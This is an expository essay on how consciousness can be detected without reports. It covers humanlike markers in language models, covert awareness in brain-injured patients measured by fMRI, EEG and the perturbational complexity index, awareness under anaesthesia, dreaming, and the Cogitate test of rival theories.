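Their model gives sensible answers for a human and a thermostat, but this is a weak check. A human has the required organization at every level and a thermostat has next to none of it, so almost any weights would give the right answers. We would learn more from a system that meets the requirements at some levels and not at others, if we already knew whether it was conscious. Language models are such systems, but we are still trying to find out whether they are conscious.

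### Markers learned from people

Because a language model learned to talk from us, it may show a marker simply because people do, whatever is going on inside it.

In the example above, 80% of systems with experience show the marker, and so do 20% of those without. Suppose that training on human text produces the marker in three quarters of the systems that would otherwise lack it. Then 95% of systems with experience show it, and so do 80% of those without. The ratio of the two rates falls from 4 to about 1.2, so finding the marker raises the probability of experience only from 0.30 to 0.34.

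Many weak markers can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Ten independent markers, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.73. But if all ten come from imitating people, they aren't independent, and together they may be little more evidence than one alone. Shiller and colleagues assume that their indicators are independent, as a simplification. Grouping the indicators under features reduces double counting, because even a hundred signs of intelligence can only show that a system is intelligent. Grouping doesn't help if imitation produces signs of several features at once.

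One way round the problem is to keep text about inner experience away from the system. Bayne and colleagues describe a proposed test in which an AI system is cut off from outside information and passes if it seems to develop and use ideas about inner experience by itself. A system that had never read about feelings but began to wonder whether its own perceptions were like those of others would be much more interesting than a chatbot that says it is sad. But it would be very hard to train a capable language model without such text, because people write about what they see and feel in nearly everything, from novels to product reviews.

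Researchers can also look for markers inside the system, such as a global workspace, as Butlin, Long and colleagues do. A model could learn to output the claim that it has a workspace without having one, so finding the workspace is better evidence than the claim. Training on human text might still produce a real workspace, if that helps the model predict what people write, and a workspace theorist should take it seriously despite its origin. Someone who thinks experience requires a living body will give it no more weight than a chatbot's claim to be sad.

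## Whether experience and responsiveness come apart

Doctors need markers of experience only if patients can have experiences without responding. The best-known evidence that some do comes from patients with severe brain injuries.

### The patient who imagined tennis

In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues described a young woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative after a road accident. While she lay in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, they asked her to imagine playing tennis for half a minute and then rest. At other times, they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. In healthy people, imagining tennis activates areas that plan movement, and imagining the house activates areas that help with navigation. According to Hawkins, the patient's brain activity was indistinguishable from that of healthy volunteers.

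Some critics suspected that the word "tennis" had triggered the activity automatically, without the patient deciding to imagine anything. Owen's team replied that the activity continued until she heard the instruction to rest. They also saw no such activity in a healthy volunteer who heard sentences that merely mentioned tennis.

Four years later, Martin Monti and colleagues gave the same tasks to 54 patients, and five succeeded. Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus on covert awareness*, report that one of the five used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes-or-no questions about his life. Hawkins adds that when doctors examined another, who had a vegetative diagnosis, more thoroughly at the bedside, they found responses that the earlier examination had missed, which showed that the patient was minimally conscious.

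In *cognitive motor dissociation*, a patient responds to commands with brain activity that fMRI or EEG can detect, but not with behaviour.

### One patient in four

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined data on 353 adults from six specialist centres. Half of the patients had been injured at least eight months earlier. Trained staff examined each patient with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, and within a week the patient also had a test with fMRI, EEG or both. In these tests, patients were told, for example, to imagine playing tennis, to imagine opening and closing a hand, or to try to open and close it.

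Of 241 patients who neither followed commands nor said anything intelligible at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed commands in fMRI or EEG tests. Of the other 112 patients, who did respond to commands or speak at the bedside, only 43 (38%) passed the same tests.

| Bedside diagnosis | Patients | Passed on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious state, minus | 101 | 32 (32%) |
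| Minimally conscious state, plus | 77 | 26 (34%) |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 35 | 17 (49%) |

The figure of one in four, which Hawkins applies to vegetative patients, also covers patients in the "minus" category, who already show some sign of awareness, such as following a moving mirror with their eyes. Among patients in a coma or vegetative state, the proportion was one in five.

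It is also not an estimate for hospitals in general. Some centres enrolled consecutive patients in intensive care, while others saw patients who had survived for months or years after the injury and whose families had brought them to a research centre. The centres also used different tasks and analyses, and their rates of cognitive motor dissociation ranged from 2% to 45%. The cause of the injury seems to matter too. Among patients who didn't respond at the bedside, 36% of those with a head injury passed, compared with 9% of those whose heart had stopped, which starves the whole brain of oxygen.

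A bigger worry is that the methods hardly agreed with one another. Bodien and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two tests agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.02 to 0.04 between fMRI and EEG, and 0.09 to 0.15 between either of them and the bedside examination. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may have fluctuated between tests, or that the methods may measure different things.

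Some of the passes could also be false alarms. Among the unresponsive patients, 46% of those who had both tests passed at least one, compared with 18% of those who had only fMRI and 13% of those who had only EEG. A second test gives a patient another chance to show awareness, but it also adds another chance of a false alarm. If each test gave a false alarm in 5% of patients with no awareness, about 10% of them would pass at least one of the two. That can't explain a rate of 46%, and the centres had designed their analyses to avoid false alarms. The risk is still a reason to repeat the test before telling a family that a patient is aware.

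### Why a negative scan proves little

Failing an fMRI or EEG test is weak evidence that a patient is unconscious. The clearest evidence of this is that 69 patients who had responded at the bedside failed the test. Even among healthy volunteers, only about 70% passed at some centres.

The scanner tests are harder than squeezing a hand once. A patient in the scanner has to be awake and attentive, understand an instruction, remember it, and keep switching between imagining and resting for several minutes. Hawkins describes a study by Jonathan Bardin and colleagues in which three patients showed no sign of following commands on fMRI. One of them later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

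Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient can follow commands. Suppose also that the test detects 38% of patients who can, as it did among those who responded at the bedside, and gives a false positive in 5% of those who can't. If the patient passes, the probability rises to 77%. If she fails, it falls only to 22%, which gives the doctor little reason to treat her differently.

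Levante-EMV's *Una nueva tecnología detecta consciencia oculta en pacientes que no responden* (2026) reports on a University of Bath study in which Naomi du Bois and colleagues trained patients over repeated EEG sessions with live feedback. Of these patients, 73.8% learned to control their brain activity reliably by imagining movements. The group included people with locked-in syndrome, who are known to be conscious, so the result isn't comparable with Bodien's 25%. But it suggests that some patients who fail once would pass with practice.

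### Covert cognition or covert experience?

A patient who passes has understood an instruction, remembered it and followed it. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* gives the usual argument that such a patient is aware: the task requires her active participation, and she couldn't participate without awareness. In the largest such study to measure blood flow in the brain by shining near-infrared light through the skull, seven of 50 apparently unaware patients passed.

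The argument works if "aware" means that the patient has registered the command, but less clearly if it means that she has experiences. In Block's terms, she has access consciousness of the command because it is available to her for reasoning and the control of action. This doesn't settle whether she also has phenomenal consciousness.

Specialists don't usually separate experience from responsiveness. Schnakers and colleagues cite an earlier review that found 25 labels for the condition, and they asked an international panel of 96 experts which they preferred. In the final round, 83% accepted "covert awareness", 66% "covert consciousness" and only 34% "covert cognition". But these votes were about terminology and aren't evidence of what the patients feel. A single article may also use "consciousness" in more than one sense. Hawkins describes cognitive motor dissociation as covert consciousness,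 yet writes that 15% to 30% of these patients "will not regain consciousness at all". Presumably she means that they will never respond at the bedside.

There are still good reasons to think that patients who pass have experiences. Stimuli that healthy people don't consciously perceive, such as masked arrowheads, can bias their choices, but there is little evidence that such a stimulus can make someone carry out an unfamiliar instruction for half a minute and then stop. Shea and Bayne also argue that abilities that accompany experience in healthy people probably accompany it in these patients too.

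Some patients have also answered questions about their own experience. In 2012, Owen asked Scott Routley, a Canadian who had been classed as vegetative for 12 years, whether he was in pain, and the scan indicated that he was not. We have much the same reason to believe Routley as to believe a locked-in woman who answers the same question by looking up or down, though the risk of misreading a scan is greater. A patient who only imagines tennis on request is probably having experiences during the test, but we don't learn whether she is aware all day or for a few minutes at a time, or whether she is in pain.

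### What guidelines advise

Guidelines differ in how strongly they support testing for covert responses. According to *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury*, both the American and the European Academy of Neurology recommend adding brain imaging or EEG when repeated bedside examinations are ambiguous. The American guideline, from 2018, says only that doctors "may" do this, and grades the recommendation as weak. In 2020, Britain's Royal College of Physicians wanted more research before hospitals used the tests routinely. The most recent of the four, the German guideline *The Neurological Rehabilitation of Adults With Coma and Disorders of Consciousness* (2023), describes the misdiagnosis rate as unacceptably high and calls the repeated use of established bedside scales essential.

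Hawkins says that many professional societies now recommend routine testing for cognitive motor dissociation, but this overstates the American and British advice. Bodien and colleagues report that only a few academic centres have the equipment and trained staff, so most hospitals could not test routinely anyway. Even among the experts in Schnakers and colleagues' study, only 28% used tests that involve asking the patient to do something.

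One argument for testing is that the result helps predict recovery, regardless of what the patient experiences. Hawkins cites a study by Jan Claassen and colleagues of unresponsive patients with recent brain injuries. A year later, those who had followed commands on EEG were over four times as likely as the others to manage without a carer for at least eight hours a day. A family deciding whether to continue life support would want to know that. Because a negative result proves little, Hawkins recommends treating all these patients as if they might be conscious, whatever the test shows.

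### One free forearm

During many operations, the anaesthetist gives a muscle relaxant as well as an anaesthetic. The relaxant paralyses the patient, so a patient who woke up could not let anyone know. In the 1970s, the anaesthetist Michael Tunstall introduced the *isolated forearm technique* to solve this problem.

1. The anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic.
2. She inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm until no blood reaches the forearm.
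3. She injects the muscle relaxant, which spreads to the rest of the body but not to that forearm.
4. Someone tells the patient to squeeze their hand. If the patient does, they may ask for a second squeeze if anything hurts.

Pandit (2025) explains in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* that the anaesthetist can release the cuff during the operation, once the relaxant has bound to the other muscles and the rest has left the blood.

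Sanders and colleagues (2012) reported a median response rate of 37% across the studies they reviewed. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018), in *Isolated forearm technique*, counted 393 responders among 1,131 patients in 22 studies, or 35%. Rates in individual groups varied widely, from none of 68 patients to all 12.

Two large international studies of routine practice found much lower rates. In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), 12 of 260 adults responded (4.6%). In *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (2023), Richard Lennertz and colleagues tested 338 young adults with a mean age of 30. Of these, 37 responded (11%), including 13% of the women and 6% of the men.

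Much of the difference probably comes from the anaesthetic. Many of the older studies concerned caesarean sections, for which anaesthetists traditionally kept doses low to protect the baby, and Linassi and colleagues judged 16 of the 34 drug regimens in their review inadequate. The two large studies also tested patients shortly after a doctor had put a breathing tube into the windpipe, whereas many of the older ones continued testing during surgery. Age matters too, since responders in the 2017 study averaged 39 years and non-responders 51. That study also makes up almost a quarter of the patients in Linassi and colleagues' review, and without it the rate is 44%. The rate at which patients are conscious during surgery varies with the drug, the dose and the moment, so no single figure covers all cases.

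Also, not every squeeze is clearly a response to the command. Lennertz and colleagues read patients nonsense statements as a control. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the reverse, so at least a few of the movements were probably unrelated to what the patient heard. Luppi and colleagues add that the inflated cuff may hurt enough to rouse the patient.

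Pandit points out that patients with a free forearm rarely move it spontaneously, even during surgery, but do move it when told to. Patients who have had no muscle relaxant may jerk or grimace during surgery, yet in two studies with a total of 300 patients, none obeyed a command. Pandit suggests that partial paralysis itself rouses the brain, because the cortex has to deal with the mismatch when the brain sends a signal to move and the expected feeling of movement doesn't come back. He doesn't claim that the hand movements are signs of consciousness.

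His caution is reasonable for a single squeeze, but five of the 12 responders in the 2017 study squeezed a second time to indicate pain. About half of the responders in the later study did the same, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022), which announced the results before the article was published. It is hard to see why a patient who felt nothing would squeeze to indicate pain.

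None of the patients in either study remembered any of this afterwards, so doctors who only ask patients after they wake up would have missed all of them. *General Anesthesia* notes that experience under anaesthesia rarely leaves an explicit memory, whether or not it relates to the surgery.

Some people dream under anaesthesia, an experience that the isolated forearm technique would not reveal. In *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, researchers interviewed volunteers after a period of unresponsiveness. Volunteers reported dreams or similar experiences in 4 of 11 interviews after propofol, 15 of 18 after dexmedetomidine and 5 of 11 after sevoflurane. Nobody described anything that suggested awareness of the room. These proportions are rough because the researchers could not interview everyone; after sevoflurane, they interviewed only 11 of the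 30 people who had become unresponsive.

### Reports from sleep

Sleep researchers wake people and ask what they were experiencing. When Tore Nielsen reviewed 35 such studies in 2000, he found that people described an experience after about 82% of awakenings from REM sleep and 43% of awakenings from other stages. If those reports are accurate, people often have experiences while unresponsive to what happens around them.

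The reports depend on memory. A sleeper may forget an experience before she can describe it, so the figure of 43% could be too low. She might also report an experience that never took place. In 1976, Daniel Dennett suggested that the brain might assemble a dream and store it in memory without any experience, so that the person wakes up seeming to remember it.

Lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, provide some evidence against Dennett's suggestion. In 1975, Keith Hearne asked a lucid dreamer to move his eyes from side to side in an agreed pattern as soon as he realized he was dreaming. REM sleep does not paralyze the eye muscles, and the pattern appeared in the recording while the other signals showed that he was asleep. In 2021, Karen Konkoly and colleagues asked sleeping people questions, including simple sums. The dreamers answered correctly in nearly a fifth of the trials,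 mostly by moving their eyes. Some later said they had heard the question in the dream.

Ordinary dreaming is probably the most secure evidence for experience without responsiveness. A determined sceptic could say that only lucid dreams are experiences, since other dreamers send no signals. But ordinary dreams occur in much the same brain state as lucid ones, and people describe both in much the same way, so it would be odd if experience began only when the dreamer realized they were dreaming. The evidence that sleepers sometimes experience nothing is much weaker, because a person who reports no experience on waking may have forgotten it.

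### Responses without experience

The reverse case would be someone who responds appropriately but experiences nothing. There are several candidates.

| Candidate | Why experience may be missing | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic behaviour in a seizure | The person remembers nothing | Forgetting |
| Sleepwalking | Some people report no experience afterwards | Forgetting |
| Reflexes in the vegetative state | The brainstem or spinal cord can produce them | They don't count as responsive behaviour |
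| Blindsight | The person denies seeing anything | Very faint vision |

During some seizures, people smack their lips or fumble with their clothes. Others do much more complicated things. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described a man who sometimes had a seizure on his way home from work and kept walking through the busy streets. Another patient would keep driving and might discover later that he had gone through a red light.

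Penfield thought such patients had temporarily become automatons. But the first man knew about his seizures only because he couldn't remember part of the journey, and a seizure that disrupts memory would leave the same gap in someone who had seen every street. The patients with a free forearm also remembered nothing, though they had followed commands and even reported pain. The driver is slightly stronger evidence for Penfield's view because he missed the red light, but that shows a loss of attention or judgement, and drivers who are plainly conscious miss red lights too.

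The same doubt applies to sleepwalking, since even the patients whom Valomon and colleagues questioned immediately may have forgotten an experience. People report experiences after many episodes, so sleepwalking in itself doesn't show that people can act without experiencing anything.

Reflexes are the clearest case of movement without experience. After brain death, a patient's arms may still rise from the bed, because the spinal cord can produce the movement alone. A vegetative patient who pulls a hand away from pressure may be moving just as automatically. But the hospital's definition of responsiveness requires appropriate behaviour that isn't a reflex, so these movements are not counterexamples to it. Grimacing and crying are harder to classify. Doctors call them reflexes partly because they believe the patient feels nothing, so they can't also use these behaviours to show that a person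 can respond without feeling.

A blindsight patient denies seeing anything while he makes his guess, so forgetting can't explain the denial. The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that the patient may have very poor conscious vision in the blind area and be reluctant to call it "seeing". A person who has to say yes or no to a faint impression may reasonably say no, and then do well when asked to choose between an X and an O. Some patients report a vague feeling that something moved. Even if Phillips is wrong, the patient is awake and has many other experiences. Blindsight would then show that a particular response can occur without a particular experience, but not that a creature can be responsive and have no experiences at all.

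People can clearly have experiences without responding, but nobody has found an equally clear case of a person who responds sensibly and experiences nothing. Such people may not exist, or we may be unable to identify them, because the only way to do so is to ask, and a person who can answer that question well is probably conscious.

### Is imagining tennis a response?

A behaviourist can reasonably reply to much of this that Owen's patient was responsive. She heard an instruction and followed it. Her response took place in her brain instead of her hand, but it was appropriate to the instruction and wasn't a reflex. On this view, the bedside examination was too narrow, and we need a better examination rather than a new definition. Bodien and colleagues' wording helps the behaviourist, since they describe these patients as following commands.

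Newer devices make the reply even more natural. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) reports that some unresponsive patients in intensive care can control a computer tone through ordinary EEG. If a patient can change a sound that everyone in the room can hear, it seems arbitrary to say she isn't responding. The reply also applies to the isolated forearm, where the patient looks unresponsive only because a drug has paralysed her, and she responds as soon as one hand is free.

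This reply gives up much of what made the definition attractive, because any nurse can see whether a patient squeezes a hand, but only a few centres can tell whether she is imagining tennis. The behaviourist also has to say which brain responses count. A comatose patient's brain may react to a loud noise or even to his own name, and nobody takes every such reaction as proof of consciousness. The behaviourist could count only voluntary responses, but would then have to explain what makes a pattern of brain activity voluntary without saying that the patient meant to produce it.

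Dreams are a harder case. The dreaming brain is very active, but an ordinary dreamer doesn't respond to instructions and responds to little else in the room. The behaviourist can say that she is disposed to respond, because she would describe the dream if woken. But she would also describe her first school if woken, and it doesn't follow that she is experiencing it now. The dream is different because her later report is about something that was happening while she slept, and that would have happened even if nobody had woken her and she had forgotten it by breakfast. Malcolm avoided this conclusion only by denying that it makes sense to treat the dream as a separate event in the night. A behaviourist who accepts that the event took place is no longer defining consciousness by responsiveness.

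A working part of the cortex that has lost its connections to the rest of the brain would be an even harder case, because it might never be able to produce a report. In 1999, Nicholas Schiff and colleagues described a woman who had been in a vegetative state for 20 years and occasionally said a single word, unrelated to anything around her. Scans suggested that small areas involved in language were still active in an otherwise badly damaged brain. Schiff and colleagues thought these areas produced her words without her being conscious. If they are right, even speech can occur without experience, though occasional unrelated words don't show much responsiveness.

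To treat some children with severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the connections between one hemisphere and the rest of the brain but leave the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply. The child wakes up and talks, using the other hemisphere. The disconnected hemisphere receives no input from the eyes, ears or skin and can't move any muscles, so it can't receive a question or answer one. In 2025, Michele Colombo and colleagues reported that such hemispheres produce slow waves like those of deep sleep even while the child is awake. This is some evidence that the hemispheres have no experiences, but people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams. If a disconnected hemisphere does have experiences, it has them without any disposition to respond that a behaviourist could point to, and the child can't report them either.

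## Whether a theory can be tested where nobody can report

Researchers want a theory of consciousness mainly for creatures and patients that can't say what they experience, but they test their theories on people who can. Tononi and Koch describe the usual approach, which is to validate a neural correlate of consciousness on people who report and then extrapolate to cases without reports. This is like testing new scales with known weights before using them. But a shopkeeper who later doubts a reading can test the scales again with those weights, while researchers who doubt a result about an octopus can't ask it what it experiences.

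### No consciousness meter

Chalmers (1998), in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, points out that nobody has a consciousness meter, and he thinks one is impossible in principle. Such an instrument would make the search for neural correlates easy, because a researcher could read off what a volunteer was experiencing while recording his brain. Researchers instead rely on what Chalmers calls *bridging principles*, rules for inferring experience from something they can observe. They have to adopt these rules before the experiment, because without them they can't conclude anything about consciousness from the results.

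The most common rule is that a person who says she sees red is experiencing red. Chalmers considers this rule fairly safe, but it doesn't help with animals. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to press bars to show which of two rival images they saw. If a monkey could press a bar when a red light came on but could do nothing else with the information, we might suspect an unconscious connection. So the rule behind such experiments seems to be that an animal is conscious of something when the information is available for many different kinds of response.

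Chalmers reconstructs the reasoning of a typical experiment in three steps:

1. People are conscious of something when the information is directly available for report and for the control of action.
2. Whenever information is available in this way, a certain brain process occurs.
3. So that brain process goes with consciousness.

The experiment supports only the second step. Testing the first would require another way to find out what a person was experiencing. Chalmers bases the first step on judgements about what counts as conscious and on what we notice in our own case, where we can generally talk about and act on the things we are conscious of.

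This way of working favours some theories over others. If researchers count information as conscious when it is widely available, they will tend to find brain processes that make information widely available, which is what a global workspace does. Chalmers says the method almost forces some of Baars's ideas on us. He doesn't mean this as an objection, but it should worry a recurrent processing theorist such as Lamme, who believes people can have experiences they can't report. An experiment that sorts trials by report will count trials with such experiences as unconscious, and they will look like evidence against his theory.

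Chalmers also warns against using a neural correlate as a consciousness meter. In the 1990s, a popular candidate was a rhythm of about 40 cycles per second in the cortex. It interested researchers because it seemed to go with information that people could report and use. The same rhythm in a test tube would almost certainly not mean that the test tube was conscious. Chalmers says that once the correlate occurs without the ability to report and use information, we can no longer rely on it as a sign of consciousness.

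He thinks this applies in less extreme cases too, but it surely applies with less force to an unresponsive patient, who has a human brain, than to a test tube. How far we can extend a measure depends on what else differs between the original cases and the new ones.

### A magnetic pulse and one number

The *perturbational complexity index*, or PCI, is the best-known attempt to take a measure from people who can report and apply it to patients who can't. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure, which they used with 24 patients in Moscow.

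1. A researcher holds a magnetic coil against the patient's head and sends a pulse into an undamaged part of the cortex about every two seconds.
2. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the response, and a computer estimates where in the cortex it came from.
3. For each place and each moment between 8 and 300 milliseconds after the pulse, the computer writes 1 if the response stands out clearly from the background activity and 0 if it doesn't.
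4. The computer works out how far it can compress this grid of digits. It also corrects for the proportion of 1s, since a grid of almost nothing but 0s is easy to compress whatever the brain is doing.

Two short strings of digits illustrate the compression. The computer reads each string from left to right and ends a piece whenever it reaches a run of digits that hasn't occurred before. It splits 0101010101010101 into three pieces: 0, 1 and a long remainder that repeats what came earlier. It splits 0110100111000101 into seven: 0, 1, 10, 100, 111, 000 and 101. If the whole cortex responds to the pulse with the same slow wave, the grid is repetitive, like the first string. If the response spreads and develops differently in each area, the grid is more like the second.

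*Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by international experts, says the index measures integration and differentiation at the same time. Those ideas are central to integrated information theory, and Tononi helped develop the index. But the index doesn't measure Φ, and someone who rejects the theory can still use it.

In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues chose a cutoff for the index by testing 150 healthy and brain-injured people who could say whether they had been conscious. The conscious conditions were wakefulness, dreaming and anaesthesia with ketamine, which can produce vivid dreams. The unconscious conditions were non-REM sleep and anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the two groups without error. Casarotto and colleagues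 then applied it to patients who couldn't report, and Sinitsyn and colleagues later used the same cutoff.

| Patients above the cutoff | Casarotto and colleagues | Sinitsyn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally conscious | 36 of 38 (95%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Vegetative | 9 of 43 (21%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

The index values in Moscow didn't follow the patients' behaviour closely. One vegetative woman had an index of 0.56, slightly higher than the 0.52 of a man who had emerged from the minimally conscious state. Another vegetative woman had the lowest bedside score of all 24 patients, but her index was 0.45. Half of the patients received pulses at only one site, so some of the low values may be underestimates.

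### What justifies using the cutoff on patients

The conditions in the benchmark are a good reason to trust the index. Dreamers and people under ketamine don't respond to their surroundings, yet they score high, so the index doesn't just measure responsiveness. The test doesn't require the patient to hear, understand or do anything, so it avoids many of the problems with asking someone to imagine tennis. The benchmark also included people with brain injuries who could talk, so we know an injury doesn't by itself produce a low score.

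Casarotto and colleagues chose the cutoff that best separated the 150 people, so the perfect result partly reflects that choice. More importantly, the results from patients could hardly have revealed a false alarm, because a high value counts as a success in a minimally conscious patient and as a possible discovery of hidden consciousness in a vegetative one. Both readings may be right, but the results would look the same if the index were high in some patients with no experience at all.

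The benchmark's unconscious cases are also less certain than its conscious ones, because people who reported nothing may have had an experience and forgotten it. If some did, a low score doesn't rule out experience.

The index may also measure something necessary but not sufficient for experience. In a working car, the headlights come on when the battery is charged, but in a wrecked car the battery may still be charged although the bulbs are broken. Similarly, a patient's cortex might still respond in a complex way after an injury has destroyed something else that experience requires. Casarotto and colleagues say only that patients with high scores may retain a *capacity* for consciousness, which seems about right. We would need a theory to determine whether anything else is missing.

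### How thermometers got better

People who built the first thermometers faced a similar circular problem. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they had to measure the temperature, which required a thermometer they already trusted. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how they made progress without finding an independent standard.

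Even after people trusted thermometers more than their hands, they had to choose between different kinds. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested each kind by checking whether thermometers of that kind agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them to different densities. He therefore preferred air thermometers, without needing a theory of heat.

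The philosopher Matthias Michel argues that researchers can calibrate their ways of detecting consciousness too, and that sceptics demand a kind of independent check that other sciences never had. The comparison works well for measures used on healthy people. Researchers can start with simple reports, even if these are imperfect, and find that people are more consistent when they rate how clearly they saw something than when they just say yes or no. They can then judge a brain measure against the better ratings, and use that measure to identify careless reports.

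A measure is harder to extend to cases where the original standard no longer works. In the 1780s, the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to know how hot his kilns were, but he couldn't use a mercury thermometer because mercury boils well below the temperatures at which clay is fired. Clay shrinks in the kiln, so he used the shrinkage of small pieces of clay as a scale, and he linked it to the ordinary temperature scale by measuring how much a piece of silver expanded. He calculated that silver melts at about 2,600 °C, but its actual melting point is 962 °C.

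Others found the mistake with instruments based on different effects, such as the expansion of platinum or the amount of ice that hot metal could melt. Their results were far below Wedgwood's and fairly close to one another. So a measure can go wrong when we extend it to a new range, and we can discover this if several other measures work in that range and don't share its faults.

We have some of what we need to test a theory on unresponsive patients. The index, tests of command-following and scans of the brain's energy use all work on them, and these methods don't all depend on the same abilities. Some patients also recover, which gives us cases in between. We have much less for octopuses. An octopus has no cortex to stimulate, and even if someone found a suitable place to stimulate, the cutoff of 0.31 would be meaningless because it comes from human brains.

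The comparison with temperature has another limit. Temperature also melts ice and makes gases expand, so physicists could eventually say what it is without mentioning how anything feels, and stop relying on touch altogether. Researchers who study experience can correct individual reports, but they can't leave out how things feel, because that is what they are trying to measure.

### Taking away the report

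Reports can mislead researchers even when people can give them. To press a button marked "face", a volunteer has to pay attention, make a decision and remember which button to press. The brain activity behind these steps will accompany every experience she reports, so researchers may mistake it for part of the experience.

*No-report* experiments are meant to avoid this. Duman, Ehmann and colleagues (2022) explain in *The No-Report Paradigm* that researchers first find another sign that goes with people's reports, such as eye movements or pupil size, and then rely on that sign instead of asking for reports. In 2014, for example, Stefan Frässle and colleagues showed people a different image in each eye, with the two images drifting in different directions. People's eyes tend to follow the image they are conscious of, so the researchers could tell which it was without asking. When people pressed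 buttons to report which image they saw, there was a lot of activity in the front of the brain each time the image they saw changed. Much of that activity disappeared when they only watched.

In an earlier study, Melanie Wilke and colleagues showed monkeys a red disk and then suddenly surrounded it with moving dots, which can make the disk vanish from view for several seconds although it is still on the screen. They recorded from the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the visual cortex. Individual neurons there reacted to the disappearance in the same way whether the monkeys were reporting it or just watching. But slower rhythms, of about 9 to 30 cycles per second, weakened only when the monkeys were reporting. Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues take this as an example of activity related to reporting that researchers could easily mistake for part of the experience.

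Duman and colleagues aren't convinced. The monkeys saw displays that hid the disk only about half the time when they were reporting, but when they were just watching, each display either always hid the disk or never did. The difference in the slower rhythms may therefore be due to how ambiguous the display was.

Block has raised the more general problem that people who don't have to report what they see may still think about it ("there's the face again"), so the experiment may remove less of this thinking than researchers hope. Duman and colleagues have the opposite worry, that people with nothing to do start to daydream. Brain activity could then decline because they have stopped paying attention to the image, or are hardly conscious of it.

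These experiments help separate experience from reporting. But as Li and Zhang (2025) point out in *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine*, researchers still need a criterion for sorting trials into conscious and unconscious ones. Frässle's team could use eye movements because these had matched what people said they saw. Such experiments require no report, but they still rely on subjects who could report, or who had learned to do something similar.

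### Two theories make a bet

Until recently, supporters of each theory mostly tested it themselves, using methods they chose. To improve on this, the Cogitate collaboration asked rival theorists to agree on an experiment in advance. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, two years before the main results appeared. Dehaene represented global workspace theory, and Tononi, Koch and Melanie Boly represented integrated information theory. Researchers from neither side collected and analysed the data.

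*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people. The study used three methods because each has different limitations. Functional MRI (120 people) shows where activity occurs but is slow. Magnetoencephalography, or MEG (102 people), records the brain's magnetic fields and is fast but less precise about location. The other 34 people were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. Recordings from these electrodes are fast and precise but cover only some parts of the brain.

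Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to watch for two particular targets. If these were a certain face and a certain object, for example, the letters and symbols didn't matter to the task. Participants could see all the pictures clearly, and the researchers were most interested in the ones that required no response.

The theories made different predictions about where the brain would represent a picture, how it would keep the picture in consciousness, and which areas would work together.

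| | Global workspace | Integrated information |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also represents it | The back of the cortex represents it, and the front adds nothing |
| *Result* | True of faces versus objects, but mostly not of finer details | Confirmed, though the theory didn't depend on it |
| How does the experience last? | A burst of activity when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the picture is visible |
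| *Result* | First burst found, second missing | Found for the kind of picture, but not for the direction a face was pointing |
| Which areas synchronize? | Areas for faces or objects, briefly, with the front | Areas for faces or objects, throughout, with early visual areas |
| *Result* | Not found with the agreed measure, but found with another | Some brief synchrony, but nothing lasting |

The missing second burst of activity is the biggest problem for workspace theory. When a blank screen replaces a picture, people's experience clearly changes, so the workspace should update. But none of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis. The method could detect the pattern, since ten electrodes in visual areas showed it. The prefrontal electrodes could also pick up responses, since 123 of them responded when a picture appeared.

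Activity in the front of the brain also seemed to carry surprisingly little information about the pictures. A computer analysing it could distinguish faces from objects about 70% of the time, compared with over 95% for the back of the brain, but could not identify the particular face or object. It also did no better than chance at detecting whether a face pointed left, right or forwards, except in the MEG data, where its accuracy was 35%, compared with 33% for guessing. Participants saw all these details, so perhaps the prefrontal cortex doesn't broadcast everything people are conscious of.

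The biggest problem for integrated information theory is the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex. The theory claims that a network's connections, as well as its activity, determine what a person experiences, so it is hard to explain why connections would fade while the experience continues. Ferrante and colleagues admit that this analysis had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The theory's success in predicting how long activity would last was also modest, since only eight of the 53 electrodes that responded mainly to faces stayed active for as long as the face was visible.

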